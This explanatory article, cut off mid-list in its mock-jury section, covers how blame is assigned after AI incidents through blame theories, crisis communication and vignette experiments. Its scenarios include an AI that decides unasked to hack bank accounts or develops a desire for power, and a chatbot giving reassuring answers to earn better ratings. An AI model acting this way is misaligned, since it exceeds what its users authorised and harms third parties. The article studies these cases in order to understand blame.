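# How the public and regulators assign blame after AI behavior incidents

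## What an AI incident is and how people decide who is to blame

Blame after an AI failure is the judgment that some person, organization or machine deserves criticism for what an AI system said or did. Chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) now fail in public often enough for blame to have consequences. A company that is blamed can lose customers, and blame can affect who pays compensation and what regulators demand. Psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and public relations researchers have studied how people assign blame. Much of their theory predates chatbots and was developed with school exams, product recalls and nuclear power plants in mind.

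In an invented case, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, using a language model rented from an AI company. A man asks the chatbot whether his mother, who takes tablets for high blood pressure, can use a common decongestant. The chatbot replies that she can. Decongestants can raise blood pressure, and after taking one for three days she is in hospital.

There are at least six candidates for blame:

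- the developer, the organization that built the AI system or the model inside it: here, the AI company whose model gives wrong medical answers in a confident tone;
- the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use with customers or the public: the pharmacy chain;
- the user, the person who gives the system its instructions: the son, who relied on the reply;
- the victim: the mother, who did not read the leaflet in the packet;
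- an outside attacker, if somebody planted false text in the web pages that the chatbot consults;
- the AI itself.

The developer and deployer are often the same organization, but Microsoft, for example, ran its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. When the two are separate, they can divide the costs between themselves by contract, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* A customer who has never heard of the AI company will probably blame only the pharmacy.

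### Incident, crisis and scandal

An AI behavior incident is an event in which something an AI system said or did caused harm, nearly caused harm, or caused public offense. The pharmacy's bad advice is an incident, and would still be one if the mother had read the leaflet in time. An event can also be an incident when nobody came close to injury. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) cites entry 415 in that public catalogue, about an offensive Facebook translation for the Thai king's birthday ceremony. An event can meet this definition even if nobody was at fault.

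*Crisis Management and Communications*, the Institute for Public Relations' guide to the research for practitioners, defines a crisis as a significant threat to an organization's operations that can do damage if the organization handles it badly. While only the family knows about the decongestant, the chain has no crisis, even though there has been an incident. A false rumor that the chatbot had poisoned someone would be a crisis without an incident.

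A scandal also involves a moral accusation. *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2026) distinguishes all three terms in its theory of distributed responsibility, and proposes that public moralizing may, but need not, turn an incident into a scandal. The pharmacy's incident would become a scandal when people lost interest in how the chatbot works and started asking what sort of company lets a machine give medical advice to save on wages.

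### Malice, negligence and machine agency

People weigh three explanations after an incident. Malice means that someone intended the harm. In the pharmacy case, that would require a person who wanted to cause harm and did something that produced the reply, such as a saboteur who planted the false text or an employee who rewrote the chatbot's instructions. Evidence such as access logs and private messages would settle whether this happened. A chain that knew about the errors and launched the chatbot anyway did something worse than make a careless mistake, but it did not act from malice unless it wanted its customers to fall ill.

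Negligence means failing to take due care. It requires a duty, a danger that the person could have foreseen, and an available precaution that they did not take. The relevant facts here include whether the chain tested the chatbot on common drug interactions before launch, whether earlier customers had complained, and whether the developer warned against medical use.

Machine agency, the idea that the AI acted of its own accord, is harder to define because people mean different things by it. The weakest version is that the reply came from patterns the model had learned, and that nobody wrote it, asked for it or foresaw it. Engineers can check most of that. A stronger version is misalignment, meaning that the model pursued its task in ways its developer did not intend and would not approve. Evidence for this would include tests showing that the chatbot had learned to reassure people because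 reassured customers gave it better ratings. The strongest version is that the machine itself is to blame. Killoran and Park (2026) reject this in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, arguing that responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, which AI systems lack. American tort law, the law of compensation for harm, reaches a similar result because an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

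More than one of the three explanations can be true of the same event, although they are rivals in public argument. A saboteur may have planted the text, and the chain may also have failed to check its sources. The modest version of machine agency is compatible with almost any amount of negligence, because a reply may be of a kind that everybody should have expected even if nobody foresaw its details. "The AI did it" explains where the words came from, but the dispute is usually about whether someone should have stopped them.

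### The Path Model of Blame

The Path Model of Blame, which the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe set out in *A Theory of Blame* (2014), is the most detailed account of how people decide who is to blame for an event. It distinguishes blame from anger, which can be directed at the weather, and from judging an act wrong, which people can do without saying why. Blame is directed at an agent and needs justification. It is socially unacceptable to say that a man deserves blame and then decline to give a reason. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the same model, explains that communities set standards of evidence for blame because blaming can do harm. Under this model, a customer who calls a chatbot's reply appalling has judged the reply but has not yet blamed anyone.

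The path to blame begins when an observer notices an event that breaks a norm. The violation is easy to recognize here because pharmacies should not give advice that puts people in hospital.

Next the observer looks for an agent who caused the event. If there is none, the observer may feel anger or sadness but has no one to blame. A cause qualifies as an agent only if the norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behavior on purpose, which is why people assign infants little or no blame. The chatbot certainly helped to cause the harm, but whether it qualifies for blame depends on what the observer believes about chatbots. An observer who thinks it does not qualify may well look for whoever is responsible for it, just as Malle and colleagues expect a person who sees a dog bite a child in the park to look for the owner.

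The observer next considers whether the agent acted intentionally. If the observer thinks it did, which is the branch that covers malice, blame depends on the agent's reasons. A good reason, such as self-defense, leaves little blame, while a selfish or vengeful one leaves a great deal. If the observer thinks the agent did not intend the event, as in negligence, blame depends on obligation and capacity instead of reasons. The agent is blamed only if its role obliged it to prevent the event and it could have both foreseen and stopped it.

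The pharmacy case has no saboteur, so it follows the second branch. The chain has a strong obligation because its business is to supply medicines safely. It probably also had the capacity to prevent the harm, since it could have tested the chatbot on well-known drug interactions or blocked questions about drugs altogether. The developer could foresee that its model would sometimes be wrong about medicines, but it did not deploy the model in a pharmacy, and its share of the blame depends on what it told the chain. The son owed his mother some care and could have phoned a pharmacist, though he had little reason to doubt a pharmacy's own website. The mother could have read the leaflet. Small changes to the story would shift these judgments. If the chatbot had shown a notice telling people to check with a pharmacist, the son would look more careless and the chain somewhat less so.

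Malle and colleagues tested the order of the steps in their own laboratory. In one procedure, participants read about bad events and could ask any questions before judging. In another, the experimenters offered them particular kinds of information, which they could accept or refuse. Participants sought information about causes first, then intent, then reasons if the act was intentional. When the event was unintended, they often asked about prevention, but also about background details and other people's involvement, so the last part of the sequence is less orderly than the diagram suggests. When information was offered, the main pattern held even if participants had only two seconds to respond. A further experiment used sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident. Participants took longer to revise their blame when they learned Eric's reasons,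 which meant they had to reconsider the act as intentional, than when they learned whether he could have prevented it.

These tests concern people who harm other people. The 2014 paper also reports little direct evidence on obligation, because most earlier studies had held it constant. That is a weakness for AI cases, since obligation is what developers, deployers and users dispute. Nguyen and colleagues have since applied the model to the victim, user and deployer in a generative AI case, using mock jurors.

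Objections to the Path Model mostly concern the order of its steps. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, contrast "blame-late" models, in which people infer the agent's mental state before blaming, with "blame-early" models, in which they blame first and make those inferences afterward. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that judgments of blame and cause may influence each other. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, offer victim blaming as a possible exception to standard models. The Path Model can partly account for victim blaming, since people who dwell on what a victim might have done differently also rate the harm as more preventable. It has more difficulty explaining an observer who settled on a culprit before looking at any facts.

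Malle and colleagues leave the word "responsibility" out of the model. They call it "a hopelessly equivocal concept" because researchers have used it to mean causing an event, foreseeing it, intending it, having a duty to prevent it, and deserving blame for it. This matters for nearly all the research on AI, since a survey that asks who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake may be measuring any of these.

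### From school exams to crisis communication

Public relations researchers started from the work of a different psychologist, Bernard Weiner, who studied how people explain success and failure at school. In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, Weiner (1985) finds that perceived causes share three properties: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether anyone could have changed it). *Attribution Theory (B. Weiner)*, a short introduction to the subject, gives ability as an example of a stable internal cause and effort as an example of an unstable one.

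Control is the property that matters most for blame. Weiner (1979), in *A Theory of Motivation for Some Classroom Experiences*, tied it to the judgments people make of one another. In Weiner's later work on helping, people feel anger toward someone whose trouble has a controllable cause and pity toward someone whose trouble has an uncontrollable one. By 2004 researchers had tested that model in 39 studies with nearly 8,000 participants and mostly found support for it, according to Reisenzein (2014). In an AI failure, the locus is internal because the fault lies in the company's own product, but the company may still say, sometimes truthfully, that it could not have controlled the product's output.

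In 1995 W. Timothy Coombs, a communication researcher, began applying attribution theory to organizations. This work led to situational crisis communication theory (SCCT), which holds that a company should base its public response to a crisis on how responsible the public holds it. Managers first identify what type of crisis the public sees, then check for two aggravating factors, a history of similar crises and a bad prior reputation. The Institute for Public Relations guide sorts crisis types into three groups, and the pharmacy case could fit any of them.

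| How the public sees the event | Responsibility of the company | What happened in the pharmacy case | Response, with no aggravating factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering by an outsider | Minimal | A saboteur planted false drug information | Safety instructions and sympathy |
| Technical error | Low | The model malfunctioned | The same, plus an excuse or a justification |
| Human error or management misdeed | Strong | Staff skipped the tests, or managers ignored them | The same basic response, plus compensation or an apology |

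The company gives victims the instructions and the sympathy in every case. The guide ranks nine other strategies by how far they accommodate victims, from attacking the accuser, denial and scapegoating to compensation and full apology. It reserves denial for rumors and for challenges to the company's conduct. A company with a bad history should use a more accommodating strategy, so a technical error after earlier technical errors calls for compensation or an apology. Serious harm calls for compensation whatever the type of crisis, so the chain should pay in all three versions if a customer is in hospital.

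In AI incidents, technical error is hard to separate from human error. SCCT developed around industrial accidents and defective goods, where a machine part can break even though everyone did their job. A language model has no part that breaks in this way. People chose its training data, tested it or did not, and decided where to use it, so almost any chatbot failure can be described as either kind of error. A company has an interest in calling it technical, because technical errors attract less blame. SCCT also assumes a single organization facing its public, and Torkestani and Mansouri argue that such models do not fully specify what happens when developer, deployer, vendor and user share control.

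### Mind perception

Mind perception is how much of a mind people think something has. Researchers divide it into agency, the capacity for planning and self-control, and experience, the capacity for pain and pleasure. Blame is linked mainly to agency, because people are less inclined to blame something they think cannot plan or restrain itself.

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, predict from this that consumers will react less negatively to a brand when an algorithm made the harmful error than when a human employee did, because they see less agency in the algorithm and so hold it less responsible. But people may not see a chatbot that converses fluently and calls itself "I" as an algorithm at all. Killoran and Park observe that people perceive human-like agency in modern AI systems, and that this makes the systems compelling targets for blame. The theory's prediction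 therefore depends on how much mind people see in the particular system, which researchers have to measure.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The accounts so far describe how people assign blame, whereas the responsibility gap is an argument about whom they can justly hold responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. For ordinary machines, this premise gives clear answers. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. If a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when the technician on Earth can barely see and signals take twenty minutes, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

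A learning machine makes it harder to divide responsibility between manufacturer and operator, because it changes its own rules while it operates. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and causing a large financial loss. The elevator met its specification, which was to learn. Its manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, and its operator did not command it. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of such actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and because people will not give up the machines, this leaves a gap in responsibility. Systems that learn by trial and error also have to make errors in order to learn, so not every error can count as a defect.

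The argument is strong for a single event but weaker for a type of event. Nobody at the pharmacy chain could have predicted that sentence about that decongestant, but they could have predicted that a chatbot answering thousands of questions about medicines would get some of them dangerously wrong. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the elevator's maker might still be responsible for selling such elevators without properly warning of the dangers. Later, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into four. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not produce a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. Matthias has more recently emphasized corporate power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

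The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that responsibility falls on the wrong person, rather than on nobody, as Matthias holds. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, and the technology's reputation survives.

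Elish's main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed open, and the operators misread the situation because the control room displayed misleading information about the cooling water. They shut off pumps that would have helped. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error". On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automation disengaged, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. All 228 people on board died. American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, and a typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew of the sensor problem.

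The pattern appeared again in a third case, closer to AI, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

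Elish does not think this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Its operators could detect the malfunction only from patients' complaints of pain, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely straight after a highly publicized accident, and when the system worked as its designers intended but the design itself was at fault. The evidence is a handful of selected accidents and their coverage, mostly American, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. In the pharmacy case, the nearest human is the son, but it could also be a junior pharmacist whom the chain had asked to "review" several thousand chatbot conversations a day.

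### Where the theories disagree

Suppose there was no saboteur and nobody meant any harm. The Path Model puts most of the blame on the chain, which had the clearest duty and the best chance to prevent the harm. Under SCCT, the chain's share depends on whether the public sees the error as technical or human. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's version of mind perception predicts that people would blame the chain less than if a pharmacist at the counter had given the same advice. Elish's work suggests that the blame would fall on the son or the overworked reviewer. Matthias doesn't predict public opinion, but if ordinary people share the sense of justice that the argument appeals to, they should hesitate to blame anyone.

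The sharpest disagreement is about whom people blame when they regard the AI as mindless. On one view, they see the error as nobody's doing, so the company receives less blame. On the other, they blame the AI's owner because a mindless thing cannot be blamed, as with the dog in the park. An experiment can distinguish between these views only if researchers ask about the company and the AI separately.

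SCCT and the Path Model also disagree about technical errors that someone foresaw. If the chain's own staff had warned of bad drug advice, SCCT would still suggest low responsibility because the error was in the model's output, while the Path Model would suggest a lot of blame because the chain could clearly have prevented it. How much people blamed the chain would then depend largely on whether the warnings became public.

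Elish's cases may be consistent with the Path Model, even though blame fell on people who could do little to prevent what happened. If newspaper readers thought the operators had full control, they reasoned as the model describes but from a false premise, and better information should have moved the blame elsewhere. If people still blame the operator after learning how little the operator could do, the blame-early critics are closer to the truth. Researchers can test which explanation is right, and the answer matters in practice because publishing an investigation corrects public blame only if the blame rests on a false premise.

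No single kind of evidence can answer all these questions. In vignette experiments, people judge short written cases whose details vary at random between groups. These experiments can show that a detail changes blame, but only for invented events and strangers. Surveys and interviews record whom people say they would hold to account, though respondents may understand the question in different ways. Press archives and incident databases show which explanations circulate after real events, but journalists and editors chose those events. Case histories show what a company said, when it said it, and whether the facts later supported it. Court rulings establish who must pay under existing law, and regulatory actions establish who has a duty to prevent the next incident, but neither measures public opinion.

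## Experiments on blaming the AI, the user or the developer

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used one invented crime to study how people divide blame among an AI, its user and its developer. In the scenario, a user named Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and never mentions a bank or a crime. The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at "Zonda National Bank", which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

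The researchers recruited British and American participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Because the scales were separate, participants could blame every party heavily or none at all.

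Fifty people read the basic story. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and Brown's at 45, with similar gaps for causation (80.4 against 42.2) and foresight (67.9 against 38.1). Their ratings of Brown's blame varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

Participants may have judged the AI more harshly than Brown because it was closer to the harm, because it broke the law and Brown did not, or because it chose what to do. In their written explanations, they mentioned intent or foresight most often (26% of responses), then autonomy (20%) and norm-breaking (18%). Carro and Lagnado then varied the story to test these reasons separately, with new participants for each version.

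### The same bank hack in nine versions

The table gives the mean blame in each version.

| Version of the story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | not in story |
| AI tells a man to hack the bank | 87.1 | 57.3 | not in story |
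| AI tells a man to make money, he decides to hack | 93.9 | 25.9 | not in story |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its own test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asks for money, developer did too little testing | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| User orders the hack, AI has two parts | 92.9 | 48.1 (model), 49.7 (tool) | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI has two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) | not in story |

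The first three rows come from about 160 people in three groups. When Brown ordered the hack, his blame was 37 points higher and the AI's was 26 points lower than when he only asked for money, although the AI carried out the same hack both times. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because only the version where he orders the hack calls Brown "a malicious user".

Giving the AI still more freedom barely changed how participants assigned blame. In the third version, Brown only tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign. The AI develops a desire for power and hacks the bank to get it. Participants blamed the AI no more than when it had picked only the method. They also gave Brown 49.4 points of blame even though he had asked the AI for nothing, perhaps because some people are reluctant to give anyone in the story a very low score.

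Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and Brown carried it out. Brown received 87.1 points when he followed an AI's explicit order to hack the bank, about as many as when he gave that order to an AI. When the instruction was only to make money and Brown chose hacking, he received 93.9 points, 20 more than an AI that made the same choice. An AI that told him to make money received 25.9, roughly half of what Brown got for the same request. Participants therefore blamed a human more than an AI for the same conduct.

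The researchers then added a developer. In one version, the developer's security tests had shown that the AI could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested enough to find the problem. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both versions, at 77.8 and 82.2, a difference that could easily be chance. This is surprising, since ignoring a known danger seems worse than failing to look for one. But the version in which the developer ignored its tests also included a malicious user, who may have drawn some of the blame.

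When Brown only asked for money, adding a developer to the scenario lowered his blame from 49.7 to 36.4, even though the new version also had him go grocery shopping and leave the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. The AI's blame did not change reliably, so people apparently treated the developer's failure as an excuse for the user but not for the AI.

Finally, the researchers divided the AI into a language model, which interprets the request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When the AI chose the method, participants blamed the tool somewhat more than the model. Brown's blame dropped to 28.2, although the story contained no new person or wrongdoing. Describing the AI in more detail seems to have been enough to make its user look less important.

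Comparisons between the studies deserve some caution because Carro and Lagnado recruited participants for each study separately, although they randomly assigned people to the versions within each one. Participants who read about the developer were on average eight or nine years older than those who read the story without a developer.

### Why choosing the method matters more than being close to the harm

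When the choice was between Brown and the AI, participants put most of the blame on whichever of them had decided to hack. Closeness to the harm doesn't explain this, because the AI was the last to act before the harm whenever it did the hacking, and so should have received the most blame regardless of who picked the method.

Carro and Lagnado explain this by how reliably the user's instruction leads to the harm. An AI that does exactly what it is told works like a mechanism that carries out the user's decision. The user can predict the result, so people trace the harm back to the order. A request to make money could lead to many outcomes, most of them legal, so its link to the hack is weak, and the AI's own choice explains much more of why the hack happened.

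The experiments also draw on the psychologist Mark Alicke's "culpable control" model, in which people assign blame by considering whether someone acted freely, how directly the act caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or expected it. An AI following orders causes the harm directly but seems to have had little freedom and no wish of its own.

Participants did not extend this excuse to a human who followed orders, presumably because a person can refuse an AI's instruction. In an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues with two humans, people likewise saw the one who carried out the act as the main cause. Blame may therefore depend on the freedom to refuse. Developers train many chatbots to refuse requests like Brown's order, but none of the stories mentions this. Readers might sympathize less with an AI if they knew it could have refused.

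Closeness still had some effect. The tool that carried out the plan to hack a bank received nine points more blame than the language model that had turned a request for money into that plan. If choosing the method were all that counted, the language model should have received the most blame. The nine-point difference is small compared with the 26 and 37 points that separated the versions with and without an explicit order.

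In the pharmacy case, the son asked an innocent question and the chatbot wrote the answer. These results suggest that people would put little blame on the son and much more on the chatbot and any developer that hadn't tested it enough. The results don't fit well with the prediction, drawn from Elish's idea of crumple zones, that the nearest human takes the blame.

### Experiments with cars, robots and real AI failures

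Earlier experiments disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020), participants judged stories in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver is in charge and the other monitors, and either can be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants put far more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When the driver in charge failed to swerve and the monitor failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

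This gap between human and machine was about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies, where the ratings combined blame and causal responsibility. The machine's score was lower when a human was in the car. It was 75.6 when the machine drove alone, 59.5 when a human monitored it, and 48.5 when it monitored a human. The gap shrank in later studies, to 10.7 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles about the crash and 2.6 points in a replication with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. It ran in the same direction in 82% of the demographic subgroups, but 2.6 points is too small to predict much about any one juror or newspaper reader.

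In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed a machine driver more than a human driver for the same mistake. In two studies, with 198 and 317 people, participants read about cars with only one driver, described to some as a human and to others as a machine. Blame for both kinds of driver was highest in simple situations, averaging about 73 out of 100 per story in the larger study, compared with 61 in novel situations and 47 in complex ones. Participants made no special allowance for machines in novel situations, although the researchers had reason to expect it because automated cars handle those situations badly.

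Franklin and colleagues considered whether people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better, but their participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving. People who trusted automated vehicles more did blame them more, which may mean that they held the machines to a higher standard, but trust explained only about 3% of the variation in blame.

In a larger experiment with 2,647 people, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers when the story didn't specify the details of the accident. Intent and the effort made to prevent the accident were crucial to people's judgments. Some of the extra blame on machines may therefore come from what people assume about them when they don't know what happened.

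*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) used a scenario in which "Jarvis" uses a new fertilizer on a potato farm and pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either a robot that makes its own decisions, a subcontracting firm or an employee of a farming company. The versions also differ in whether Jarvis knows about the side effect and whether people fall ill, which depends on the weather. Each of the 513 participants read one version and rated only Jarvis.

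Participants judged the act equally wrong whoever did it, and their judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, but when people fell ill, they blamed the robot less than either. When the robot knew of the danger, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the "inverse outcome effect" and suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because participants had no other culprit to rate and the drop in the robot's blame only just reached statistical significance.

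The psychologist Daniel Shank and his co-authors based their studies on publicized AI failures. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) asked participants about seven events, including a beauty contest whose AI judge picked mostly light-skinned winners. Participants who read that the event had resulted in a moral violation thought the AI had acted more wrongly than those who did not, but they did not judge the organization, the programmer or the users to have acted more wrongly.

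Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, compared decisions by a human alone, an AI alone, a human monitoring an AI, and a human taking an AI's advice. When a human and an AI were both involved, people faulted the AI less than the human. But they faulted a human who monitored an AI less than one who acted alone or took its advice. The first finding fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, while the second suggests that people blame a monitor somewhat less for having had less control.

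Lima and colleagues asked who should pay for harm that machines caused, which the experiments above did not cover. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between Carro and Lagnado's results and those of Awad and Levine disappears if one looks at who did something wrong in each story. When only one party did, participants blamed that party more. This was true of Awad and Levine's single mistakes, and of the AI that hacked a bank after an innocent request. When a human and a machine both did wrong and the same participant rated both, the human usually received more blame. This was true of the car in which both drivers failed, the user who ordered the hack and the man who carried it out for an AI.

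Franklin and colleagues tested a machine that drove alone, so participants had no human driver to blame for the crash. Awad and Levine's machine also received its highest blame scores when it drove alone. The presence of a human driver probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of car experiments.

It does not explain why people blamed a lone automated driver more than a lone human driver, but blamed the farm robot less than the farm employee. Perhaps people see a crash as a failure of skill and expect machines to be skilled, but see pollution as a moral failure and want to hold a person responsible. The farm robot also worked for a named company, which readers might have blamed instead. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

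The studies also asked different questions. Stuart and Kneer's participants judged the robot's action as wrong as the employee's but blamed the robot less, so a finding about wrongness does not carry over to blame, or vice versa. Shank and DeSanti found that wrongness rose only for the AI, but people could still blame a developer heavily. Somebody could think that a chatbot did wrong, blame the company for failing to test it, and expect that company to pay.

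It is also unclear what people mean when they blame an AI. Awad and Levine asked about either the car or the company that designed it and got similar ratings, which suggests that "the car" may have stood in for its maker. In Carro and Lagnado's story, however, blame for the AI barely changed when participants could also rate the developer. It should have fallen sharply if "the AI" had only stood in for the developer, so at least some participants seem to have meant the machine itself.

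Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still blamed humans even when the AI had chosen the crime. They are right about what people do, but Matthias asked whether such blame is fair. The developer in the stories had also plainly failed in its duty. A developer that had tested thoroughly and still missed the problem would be a harder case and a better test of the gap.

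### Whether a human-like AI draws more blame

If people blame an AI partly because they think it has a mind, a company could escape some blame by giving its chatbot a name and a personality. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this with stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 people rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

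Each additional point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. The shares of responsibility assigned to the programmer and the government did not reliably fall. Blaming the AI was more closely linked to seeing feelings and a personality in it than to seeing awareness and planning. This fits poorly with the usual view that blame depends mainly on perceived agency.

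Because the shares of blame had to add up to 100, participants could not blame the AI more without blaming someone else less. This limits what the result shows about the company, though it doesn't explain why the company gained and the programmer did not. The first study was also correlational, so it cannot show that perceived mind caused the blame.

In a second study, Joo made the AI seem more human to some participants by describing the system that allocated COVID-19 vaccines as "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking and has a dog. The description raised perceived mind only from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7. This time, participants rated each party's blame separately. Joo concludes from the research as a whole that seeing a mind in an AI increases blame on it. The evidence that it reduces blame on the company is weaker. Scimex's press release on the research, *We're more likely to blame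 AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human*, links the lighter blame on the company to participants who had to divide blame among the parties.

Other research is divided. Stuart and Kneer cite their own earlier experiment, in which people blamed an AI more when it seemed more cognitively sophisticated. Among Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors, however, perceived mind and blame were almost unrelated. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that an error by a more human-like algorithm did more damage to the brand. A possible reason, suggested in *Who is to blame when AI fails?* (Mercieca and Castillo, 2026), is that human-like chatbots raise customers' expectations of competence and accountability, so a failure may provoke a stronger reaction.

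A human-like chatbot could thus attract more blame itself and still make customers angrier with the company. Blaming one party more need not mean blaming another less. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, the developer received around 80 points whether the AI received 49 or 68. That experiment did not vary how human the AI seemed, but it does not support the idea that people automatically blame the developer less when they blame the AI more.

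An incident may also affect how much of a mind people see in the AI. When Stuart and Kneer's robot knowingly polluted the water and people fell ill, participants credited it with less knowledge than a human in the same position, although the story gave both the same information. In open-ended answers collected for *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022), people often denied that the AI had agency, describing it as programmed and its behavior as unintentional. People who want to hold a human responsible have a motive to see the AI that way.

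### What invented cases and online samples leave out

Invented cases settle the facts in advance. Carro and Lagnado's story opens with "Investigations confirmed" and says that the AI "took the initiative". After a real incident, people often dispute whether the AI took the initiative, and the company involved has an interest in the answer. Seeing a violation is the first step toward blame, but real events can leave people unsure that anything wrong happened. Even among Shank and DeSanti's participants who read about a violation, only 43.5% were sure that there had been one.

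Carro and Lagnado's scenario is realistic. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organizations in 2026. But all five of Carro and Lagnado's studies involve the same bank, the same kind of crime and only financial losses, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that insults a customer or encourages a teenager to self-harm.

Participants also judge alone, with nothing at stake. Awad and Levine point out that the public learns about real crashes through emotional reports and opinion pieces, and hears what community leaders think. They defend the use of hypothetical cases, however, because these seem to mislead less about how people judge others than about how people would act themselves. Franklin and colleagues suspect that journalists and social networks would magnify the small differences found in their study. That is plausible, but an experiment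 in which people read and judge alone cannot confirm it.

The choice of sample can affect the results as much as the story does. When Awad and Levine showed their newspaper articles to a representative sample, the gap between human and machine shrank by three-quarters. The differences Carro and Lagnado found are mostly much larger, so a representative sample might well shrink them but probably wouldn't reverse them. Their stories also have no deployer separate from the developer, so they cannot show how people would divide the blame between a pharmacy chain and the AI company whose model it rents.

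## A mock-jury experiment on fault that the AI cannot bear

An American jury cannot assign fault to an AI system, so jurors who blame a chatbot for a loss have to assign that blame elsewhere, and their choice affects how much money the victim gets. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on this in which 199 American mock jurors judged an invented lawsuit.

Each juror judged two of four negligence cases, in three phases. In the first phase, jurors could divide fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer, which in these cases was also the developer. In the second, they had to divide it again without assigning any to the AI. In the third, they learned how their percentages would turn into money and could revise them.

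### Four cases and a lesson in legal fault

In every case the victim loses $100,000 and sues both the user and the deployer, neither of whom meant any harm.

- **Fake Kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and posts recordings in which the voice cries for help. A scammer plays one to the influencer's husband, who sends the money without phoning his wife. Nobody can tell which tool made that recording.
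- **Weight-Loss Plan:** A man gets a diet from a friend, who got it from an AI along with a warning that people with kidney conditions should see a doctor first. The friend suggests adding a weekly 24-hour fast. The man has a kidney condition, ignores the warning, and ends up in hospital because of the fast.
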